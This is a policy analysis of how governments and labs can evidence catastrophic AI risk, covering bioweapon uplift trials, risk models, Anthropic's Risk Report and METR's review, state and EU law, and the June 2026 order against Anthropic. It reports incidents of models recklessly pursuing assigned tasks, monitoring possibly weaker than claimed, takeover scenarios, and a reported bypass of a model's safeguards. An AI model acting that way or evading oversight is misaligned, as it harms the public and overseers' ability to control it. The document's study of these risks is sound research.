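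The Nuclear Regulatory Commission solves a similar problem by treating minor failures at power plants as precursors to serious accidents. When a pump breaks down, analysts use a model of the whole plant to calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. Doing the same for AI would require describing everything that has to happen between a break-in by an AI model and a situation people can't reverse, with some evidence for each step. The estimated chance of getting from one to the other would also have to be revised for each new AI model, because a more capable one might get further from the same starting point.

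The incidents are stronger evidence about the tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, because they had never included a security exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no legitimate solution. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, and harmless models always pass the tests. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers that chance to 1.1%. If they catch half, a pass lowers it only to 5.3%. Companies' claims that their models are safe depend heavily on the detection rate, and the events of 2026 are a reason to think it is lower than people had assumed.

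### METR's verdict on Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has tried to assess the risk without calculating a probability. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues for eight claims, including that models are "unlikely" to be able to misbehave seriously without detection, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that catastrophic harm from some kinds of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, notes that the company's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

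Words like these avoid false precision, but nobody can combine them reliably. If "unlikely" can mean anything from 5% to 30%, the probability that three independent, unlikely conditions all hold is somewhere between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 37. A government could reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 8,000 but would be alarmed by one of 1 in 37. Several of the claims also depend on the one about detection, because if a model could misbehave without anyone noticing, a lack of observed misbehavior would be only weak evidence that it had behaved well.

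In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented it. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

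The review is itself limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They judged the company's account of its evidence and could not check the underlying records. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although METR says that the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. These conditions would normally favour the company, so the review's criticisms carry more weight.

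A judgement that risk is low because models have limited capabilities has to be reassessed whenever those capabilities grow. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of what those models could not do. By July 2026 Anthropic had much more capable models, but the argument that risk was low still depended mostly on what the models could not do.

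Models may not remain too weak to cause a catastrophe for long. METR had much greater access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If AI does speed up its own development, evaluators will have less time before they need some other reason to believe that models won't cause a catastrophe.

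## What would a credible causal account of harm have to contain?

METR thought Anthropic had probably reached the right conclusion, but on weak evidence. A government that has to defend a rule needs an argument other people can check. Since 2024, several research groups have set out what such an argument should contain. Most of them were writing about misuse, but many of their requirements also make sense for loss of control.

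### Two critiques from 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes six steps, adapted from computer security, for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download and modify. Marginal risk is the risk these models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. An analyst should identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describe the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst should then provide evidence of marginal risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

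Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. The study on biological weapons left out four steps, including the risk that exists without open models and any evidence that the models add to it. None of the six studies could show on its own that open models increase the risk, though the studies weren't necessarily wrong.

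The same steps can also lead to a finding of danger. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images that people make of others without their consent. Such images existed before, but AI let people without editing skills produce them, several incidents had already harmed people, and defences were weak. The same researchers judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low for the models of early 2024, partly because defenders can use the same tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had discovered a security flaw by itself. Nobody could apply the 2024 rating to today's models without repeating the analysis.

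Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made similar demands of research on AI and biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Kapoor and Bommasani also helped write this paper, so the two critiques are not independent. Some of the other contributors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. The paper covers how attackers might use chatbots to get information, and how they might use specialised tools that help scientists design biological molecules. In one early study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Three later studies had one, and none showed a clear effect.

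Peppin and colleagues also found no study linking better access to information to success at any later stage of an attack. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate threat, and called for analysis of the whole chain of events.

Peppin and colleagues' summary of the evidence is out of date. Planning exercises since 2025 have found gains from AI, and the Active Site trial tested a kind of link they said was missing, whether chatbots help people succeed in a laboratory. Their call for a whole-chain analysis is still relevant because no experiment covers more than part of the chain.

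### What later work added

A government can't use a chain of events to weigh the costs and benefits of a rule unless somebody attaches numbers to the events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that every risk model should combine scenarios with estimates. The scenarios are needed because estimates made without them tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure. In the paper's view, companies that publish test scores are producing estimates without scenarios, because a model's capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves".

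*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns this into a procedure. Analysts choose a scenario and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI. They then pick indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts to give a range for how much a given score would change each number. Finally, a computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

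The procedure works best where attacks are common. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine security specialists' estimates of AI's effect on one type of attack, and could base its starting figures on case studies and intelligence about real attackers. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons, hoping to derive a threshold that outsiders could check, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Nobody has observed the annual number of sophisticated attempts, the chance that one succeeds from start to finish, or the number of deaths. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

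Researchers also disagree about how to measure what AI adds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" has no standard definition. One RAND paper uses the word for any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI institute uses it for help that AI gives to people who want to cause harm. Readers can easily mistake a result under the broader definition for a result under the narrower one.

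Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to show that the effect is smaller than that before anyone calls the model safe. The Active Site trial meets this standard for a fivefold effect. About 55 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 6.6% to 33%, and the trial had more than 75 per group. The confidence interval for its main result had an upper bound of 2.62, well below 5. But a fivefold limit may be too lenient, because a smaller improvement could matter a lot if many people might try to build a weapon.

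*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper from Los Alamos, favors detailed records over significance tests and argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such records are better for finding out which obstacle AI lowers, but not for measuring how large the effect is.

### Nine requirements

Taken together, these works suggest that a credible account should contain the following:

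1. A named kind of actor, with numbers and a motive. Kapoor and colleagues want to know who the attackers are and what resources they have. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also requires their number and how often they try.
2. The obstacles that stop this actor today. Righetti builds an account of bioterrorism around them, since somebody who faces no obstacles doesn't need AI.
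3. The obstacle that AI lowers. Peppin and colleagues want the account to specify the type of AI system too, because a chatbot and a tool for designing proteins help with different things.
4. The size of that effect, compared with the best alternative tools. Kapoor, Peppin, Vaccaro and their colleagues all insist on this comparison.
5. The obstacles that remain. This is the purpose of the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues recommend.
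6. Existing defences, and how easily society could strengthen them. Both are steps in the framework of Kapoor and colleagues.
7. A range of harm. Touzet and colleagues ask for the likelihood and severity of each scenario, with the uncertainty stated.
8. The effect of the proposed rule. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since people also get round its safeguards. An account should therefore compare the world without the rule to the world the rule would really produce.
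9. A finding that would prove the account wrong. None of these researchers puts it so bluntly. The closest is a report on a workshop of 22 specialists by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which recommends recording the evidence behind every assumption and revising the model when new evidence contradicts one.

The table applies these requirements to two accounts, one in which a lone attacker causes an epidemic and one in which an AI system escapes control. "Measured" means researchers have observed the thing itself or a harmless substitute for it. "Estimated" means someone has derived a figure from related data or structured expert judgement, and "assumed" means the claim rests on reasoning alone.

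| Requirement | Lone attacker | Escaping AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, numbers and motive | Estimated | Mostly assumed |
| Obstacles today | Partly measured | Estimated |
| Obstacle that AI lowers | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Size of the effect | Measured for 2025 models | Measured only in simulations |
| Obstacles that remain | Estimated | Assumed |
| Existing defences | Estimated | Partly measured, often in secret |
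| Range of harm | Estimated | Assumed |
| Effect of the rule | Estimated | Assumed |
| Finding that would disprove it | Stated for part of the account | None agreed |

### A lone attacker who causes an epidemic

Righetti divides potential attackers by training, from about 150,000 laboratory biologists with PhDs to about 200 million people without a scientific or technical degree, and estimates what share of each group would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year. The estimate for the biologists is 0.3 per million. It is based on very few past cases and on comparisons with other fields, and the final result depends heavily on it. If the true shares are ten times lower in every group, the risk is ten times lower too. Righetti also assumes that the share who try doubles in the two less-trained groups once AI can coach people through the work, which no experiment with volunteers can test.

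The main obstacles today are finding a suitable virus, making it, and planning an attack without getting caught. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could already make such a virus (range 23,000 to 405,000). Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials. Of the three obstacles, researchers have measured only how hard it is to make the virus, using harmless substitutes. The novice trial confirmed that few untrained people can do this laboratory work within eight weeks.

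Righetti also sets a threshold for a dangerous amount of help. A randomised trial would have to show that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points, and experts would have to judge attack plans made with AI satisfactory. Righetti estimates that this much help would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The Active Site trial found no gain from AI on its main measure, and its results were barely compatible with a gain of 10 points. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the laboratory part of the threshold, at least for novices on those tasks. There is no comparable measurement for the models of 2026.

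Less is known about the remaining obstacles. Anterola and colleagues find that AI has made much more progress on the parts of the work that depend on information than on the practical parts. If an attacker must get past every obstacle, the practical ones keep the overall chance of success low. But Anterola and colleagues warn that automation is gradually weakening some of the practical obstacles, and that an attacker may have more than one way past an obstacle. If there are three independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49% (1 − 0.8³), so a model that includes only one of them understates the risk.

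Righetti models defences simply, assuming that authorities stop the same share of attackers whether or not AI helps with the planning. If an epidemic takes hold, he assumes it kills between 100,000 and 10 million people, with a central estimate of 2.5 million. He estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI, but the 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures, which were mostly similar or somewhat lower. Their agreement is modest support, because they had seen Righetti's model and relied on much the same thin evidence.

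These figures describe the risk before any new safeguards. Forecasters have estimated how much a package of safeguards would help, but nobody has measured how many attackers a particular rule would stop.

Righetti offers a number despite such thin evidence, while Anterola and colleagues decline to set a threshold, because their aims differ. Anterola and colleagues wanted a trigger that an auditor could apply to every company. That requires a test that several developers accept, that covers the whole route to harm, and on which current models don't already score too high for the results to be informative. They found no such test. Righetti wanted to know roughly how large the danger might be, and a very wide range is enough for that. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that the same model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another.

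### An AI system that escapes control

Some requirements mean something different when the actor is an AI system. Its "numbers" are the copies in use, and its "motive" is whatever goal its training produced. The usual argument is that almost any goal gives a highly capable system a reason to acquire power and avoid being shut down. The incidents of 2026 showed models pursuing assigned tasks recklessly, which is a much weaker tendency than seeking power.

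METR judges that the main obstacle today is that the models are not capable enough. AI developers are steadily making them more capable, and benchmarks measure some of that progress. Finding a baseline is harder. An internet search can help a terrorist but can't escape human control, so comparing AI with the tools of 2021 would attribute the whole risk of escape to AI. Anthropic's simulations instead compared newer models with older ones, which is more useful for a decision about a single release.

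The largest gap in the account comes after the system escapes. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually don't spell out the physical steps that would lead to a catastrophe. To diagram those steps, Chin had to borrow from a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. A second diagram shows a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. Neither diagram includes probabilities or estimates of severity.

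Chin also offers historical parallels, including the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the army overthrew an elected government. The coup shows that an institution can quickly lose control to a force that was supposed to serve it. But the Chilean army already had soldiers and weapons, and Chin doesn't explain how an AI system would obtain anything equivalent.

It is fair not to demand one precise scenario from an account of harm, because an outcome can sometimes be predicted without knowing the exact steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, and a system much more capable than people might likewise cause harm in a way that nobody had predicted. However, we trust the prediction about chess because grandmasters have beaten countless beginners under fixed rules. There is no such record for AI systems and human societies,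 and people can change the rules by restricting a system's access or switching it off.

One AI company's safety policy calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Stelling and colleagues replied that the company should still model them, and they are right at least about the early steps. A company can describe what access its models have, what the models would have to do to avoid detection and how often monitoring catches them in tests. It can measure some of this, and the results may show which safeguards need work even if the final steps remain unknown.

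It is also unclear what evidence would count against the account. The worried and sceptical forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* expected the answer to even one of the best near-term questions to do little to settle their dispute. Someone who believes the account can explain years of safe operation by saying the models were still too weak or were hiding their intentions. Believers may be right, but they need to say in advance which results would lower their estimate. Otherwise, the opposite results can't support the account.

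### Are the requirements too demanding?

An obvious objection is that no new danger could meet all nine requirements. Carpenter and colleagues argue that no one can anticipate every route to an extreme outcome, so even a perfect account of one route would leave others out. Jackson and colleagues describe a related dilemma. Analysts normally check a risk model, such as one for floods, by comparing its predictions with what happened. Models of AI catastrophe are meant to prevent the events that would test them, so a government could not have a fully tested model until a catastrophe had happened.

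The successful examples partly support this objection. Kapoor and colleagues could show a considerable marginal risk from sexual images because people had already suffered the harm. Anterola and colleagues could start from a figure of $500 billion a year for cybercrime because criminals attack constantly. Even then, the 90% interval ran from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many later steps in their calculation used illustrative values they had chosen themselves.

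Incomplete accounts may also bias the risk estimate downward. Participants in the workshop thought many current methods produce something close to a lower bound, because analysts model only a few scenarios. If a regulator treats every unmodelled scenario as having no risk, requiring detailed accounts will lead it to underestimate the total risk.

A credible account has to address every requirement, but its author can assume some of the answers instead of measuring them, as long as the author says which ones are assumed. Righetti addressed nearly all the requirements without an epidemic to study. Readers can see that the laboratory step has some experimental support and that the number of attackers has very little, and they can change the figures in an online version of the model.

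Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model by comparing its estimates for individual steps with the results of randomised trials. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the answer changes, which shows where better evidence would help most. Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions. Suppose one model predicts 10,000 deaths a year and another predicts 100, but in both, screening DNA orders prevents half of the deaths and a chatbot filter prevents a tenth. If the two measures cost the same, screening is the better choice under either model. But the estimated benefit of each measure still differs a hundredfold between the models, so a government can't decide from the ranking alone whether to adopt an expensive one.

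More detail doesn't always make an account more credible. Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. The number of pairs of inputs that might be related also grows quickly, from 10 in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. When data are scarce, each extra step can add another guess and make the result look more precise than it is. A short account with clearly stated gaps may be more reliable than a long one with a number for everything.

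Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators don't have to rely on risk estimates alone. In the five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, regulators combine probabilities with fixed requirements that rule out certain unacceptable events. An equivalent rule for AI might require proof that operators can always shut a system down. That would avoid arguments about the annual probability of a takeover, but Touzet and colleagues accept that developers don't understand today's models well enough to give such strong guarantees.

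The objection is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for the lone attacker. If all nine requirements need measured answers, no amount of loss-of-control risk can be shown before it is too late. But if assumptions are enough for every requirement, an author can justify any rule by choosing suitable ones. European judges faced a similar problem in the *Pfizer* case, and they required some scientific support but not proof. By that standard, the early steps of a loss-of-control account now have some support from real incidents and simulations, while the last steps are still close to conjecture.

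### Who can check evidence that nobody can safely publish?

A complete account of a biological attack would help an attacker, because it would show which obstacles matter most, which ones AI makes easier to overcome and where the defences are weak. Some secrecy is therefore justified. But secrecy also protects companies and officials from criticism, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it is serving.

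Jackson and colleagues recommend several levels of disclosure. The public would see the general findings, and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and figures. Some participants in their workshop thought that a model's structure, meaning its factors and how they connect, may be more useful to share than the exact values, which can be more sensitive. But the structure isn't enough for a public debate about regulation, because two people can agree on it and still put the annual risk at 0.005% and 1%. Righetti published figures for whole populations, which suggests that many of the numbers can be public.

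The people who check the secret evidence need relevant expertise and, in some cases, a security clearance. Few people have both, and the same specialists may end up designing the tests and judging the results. Three of the four early planning studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Jackson and colleagues argue that an organisation shouldn't advise a developer and later audit it, and mention assigning auditors at random as one way to reduce conflicts of interest. They also propose legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation because companies were reluctant to give safety information directly to their regulator.

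A reviewer's access to a company's records matters as much as the reviewer's independence. A reviewer who sees only the company's account, like METR's, can find weak reasoning but may not notice that evidence was selected misleadingly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a partial remedy for experiments. Researchers would register a sensitive study with a government AI institute before collecting data, and independent experts would review the plan in confidence. The institute could later confirm that the researchers had reported the outcome they originally chose, without revealing how the experiment worked.

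If the government holds the secret evidence and also wants the rule, another part of the state, such as a legislative committee or a court that can hear evidence in private, has to check it. Otherwise the public can rely only on the claims of the officials who are asking for the power.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish their risk models with the dangerous details removed. A useful public version would identify the kind of actor and harm, and mark each step as measured, estimated or assumed. For an experiment, it would give the AI model and date, whether the safeguards were active, what the comparison group could use, the number of participants and the results for both groups. It would also give the final estimate with its range, name the reviewers, and disclose who paid them, what they were allowed to see and whether anyone could block their conclusions. Hong and colleagues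 published such details about an experiment in their paper on the novice trial, without publishing instructions for a weapon.

The summary should also say whether the withheld evidence makes the risk look higher or lower. METR did this for the examples that Anthropic had withheld. Without describing them, it said that they made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, which readers of the company's report alone would have had no reason to suspect.

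## On what evidence have governments acted, and should they have waited?

Governments have acted without waiting for anyone to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for the most advanced models that mostly require companies to look for dangers and report what they find. None requires a numerical probability of harm. The most drastic measure so far was a US order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. The government published very little evidence for the order, and its concern was hacking, not weapons of mass destruction.

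### What the laws count as catastrophic

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

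The figures set how bad the outcome must be. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives 100 people instead of 50, so legislators changed that figure while drafting the law. The law sets no figure for how likely the outcome must be, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and it doesn't define those words. Forecasters who put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.005% and those who put it at 1% could both call it foreseeable, and the law doesn't settle whether either figure is material.

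The definition includes a baseline. It excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form in a public source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore argue that a textbook already provides similar information, but it can't use a rival's chatbot to make that argument. This baseline is close to OpenAI's, which is the tools available in 2021.

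As first proposed, New York's RAISE Act set a stricter test, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered harms of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In March 2026 the state replaced that definition with California's, almost word for word. The amended text from the New York State Senate adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

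The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the risk that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by making them significantly easier for malicious actors, and the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for either risk. Companies that sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may do so in words. One of the Code's examples combines a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high".

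The Code requires more justification. Before releasing a model, a company must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, including what safety margin it has allowed for errors in its tests. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which comes close to naming a finding that would prove the explanation wrong. Companies may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria for that judgment themselves.

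| | Harm that counts | Must companies estimate a probability? | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York | Same as California | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| EU Code | No fixed amount | Yes, but words are enough | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

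All three decide which companies to cover using measures of size rather than danger. California and New York cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that hundreds of models may soon pass that threshold, although they had written the rules with 5 to 15 companies in mind. A specialised tool for designing biological molecules may need much less computing power than a chatbot, so these thresholds could miss some of the models that matter most for biology.

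Legislators in both states based their laws on a modest claim, that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. An agency would need much stronger evidence to pass the benzene test, but the test doesn't apply to legislatures, and the duties they imposed are fairly light. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but neither state set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model.

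### Safeguards without a finding of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explained that the company had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required these safeguards. Anthropic could not rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model.

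OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and complete tasks by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability. It applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

Both companies had put the burden of proof on themselves, as the law puts it on makers of new medicines. The Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, gave some reason to think they had acted early, but its results were imprecise and came out nine months after Anthropic's decision. By the time better models appeared, the companies had already built and tested their filters.

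The safeguards also had a drawback, since filters sometimes block legitimate research. Anthropic acknowledges in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users have complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the June order covered, are too broad. Still, a narrow filter that the company can loosen the following month is a fairly small burden to impose against a danger it can't rule out. The larger weakness of these decisions is that they were voluntary. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, as Anthropic did when it put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out. California allows such changes but requires large developers to publish and justify them within 30 days.

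### The June 2026 order

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter prohibiting foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

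Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Three days later the government had still not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a small group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

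The public therefore had to rely on two conflicting accounts, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, Fox Business). Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

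Settling the dispute over marginal risk would have required testing Fable 5 and its rivals on the same tasks, but the government published no such comparison when it acted. Withdrawing Anthropic's models removed very little risk if the company was right, because attackers could use another company's. If Sacks was right, the government had reason to worry about any model with similar abilities and safeguards, but according to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

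In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which says he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these "trusted partners". On 1 July, 19 days after the original order, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government was removing the controls, and Anthropic restored both models. Other companies can't learn from the phrase "appropriate safeguards" what would have prevented the order, or what might lead to the next one.

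Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The progressive Center for American Progress sees an emerging licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the order is the compulsory approval system that the president had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. Lawyers also doubt that letting someone send questions to a model on an American server counts as an export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

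It is reasonable to act quickly, because an emergency power would be useless if officials had to complete a study before using it, and a method of getting around safeguards can spread in hours. But this justifies only a short suspension, after which officials should have to show their evidence to somebody who can reject it. The same issue could arise with biological and chemical weapons. Just Security explains that the US Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and the department has often used this power for computer chips. It could try to use it on an AI model after a worrying biology test, again without publishing the test.

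### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills for a more regular process, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer. The word "dangerous" doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and the bills differ in how they would handle gaps in it.

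Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. When approval is required, missing evidence normally delays the release, because the regulator can withhold approval until it is satisfied. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a decision to block a model would probably depend more on the regulator's judgement in each case.

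The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies so that officials could gather evidence themselves instead of relying on a company's summary. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Courts would judge harm that had already happened, so nobody would have to estimate its probability in advance. Liability works poorly for the largest catastrophes, since a million deaths at $13 million each would come to $13 trillion, more than any AI company could pay. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

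Some developers accept that governments should have such powers. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments find its risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Going by the evidence the government had published, the June order met neither condition.

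### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice that governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but the harm may come first if they wait for strong evidence.

Research on biological weapons shows why it is difficult for governments to wait for stronger evidence. As of 2024, planning exercises with comparison groups had found no clear effect of AI, but within a year Anthropic's exercise found a large one. A government that insists on a laboratory trial of the current models may never be ready to act, because new models come out before the results do.

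Waiting can still make sense if a government knows which result it is waiting for, when that result will arrive and what it will do in the meantime. For example, the University of Virginia is studying whether protocols that received good grades work in the laboratory, and the results could change how much weight regulators give to written tests. But waiting for evidence about the annual probability of an AI takeover has no obvious end.

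California waited once, in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report led to SB 53, a less strict law, a year later. No AI catastrophe happened in between, but such a short period is hardly evidence that waiting was right.

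### Who should have to wait for proof?

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was one of the main writers of that California report. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should decide what counts as credible evidence and base their rules on it. They don't ask governments to wait for that evidence before doing anything. They also want policies that produce more of it, such as incentives to test models before release, disclosure of companies' safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers.

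Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to a stricter version of this position in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but warn that governments that demand too much of it before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. The available evidence is a biased sample because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms leave no record. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

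The point about bias fits what has happened with AI. Anthropic chose which five cases of worrying biological research to publish, and METR found that examples Anthropic had withheld made the company's monitoring look weaker. The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. It shows that companies may demand proof in bad faith, but not that everyone who asks for proof is wrong. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. Even researchers who worry that AI helps novices make weapons consider the evidence mixed.

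The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study AI risks, and many of these goals resemble the proposals in *Science*. The groups mainly disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. A high standard of proof makes it more likely that there will be no rule, which at present usually means that companies release their models. The standard therefore determines whether developers or the public bear the consequences of not knowing the risks.

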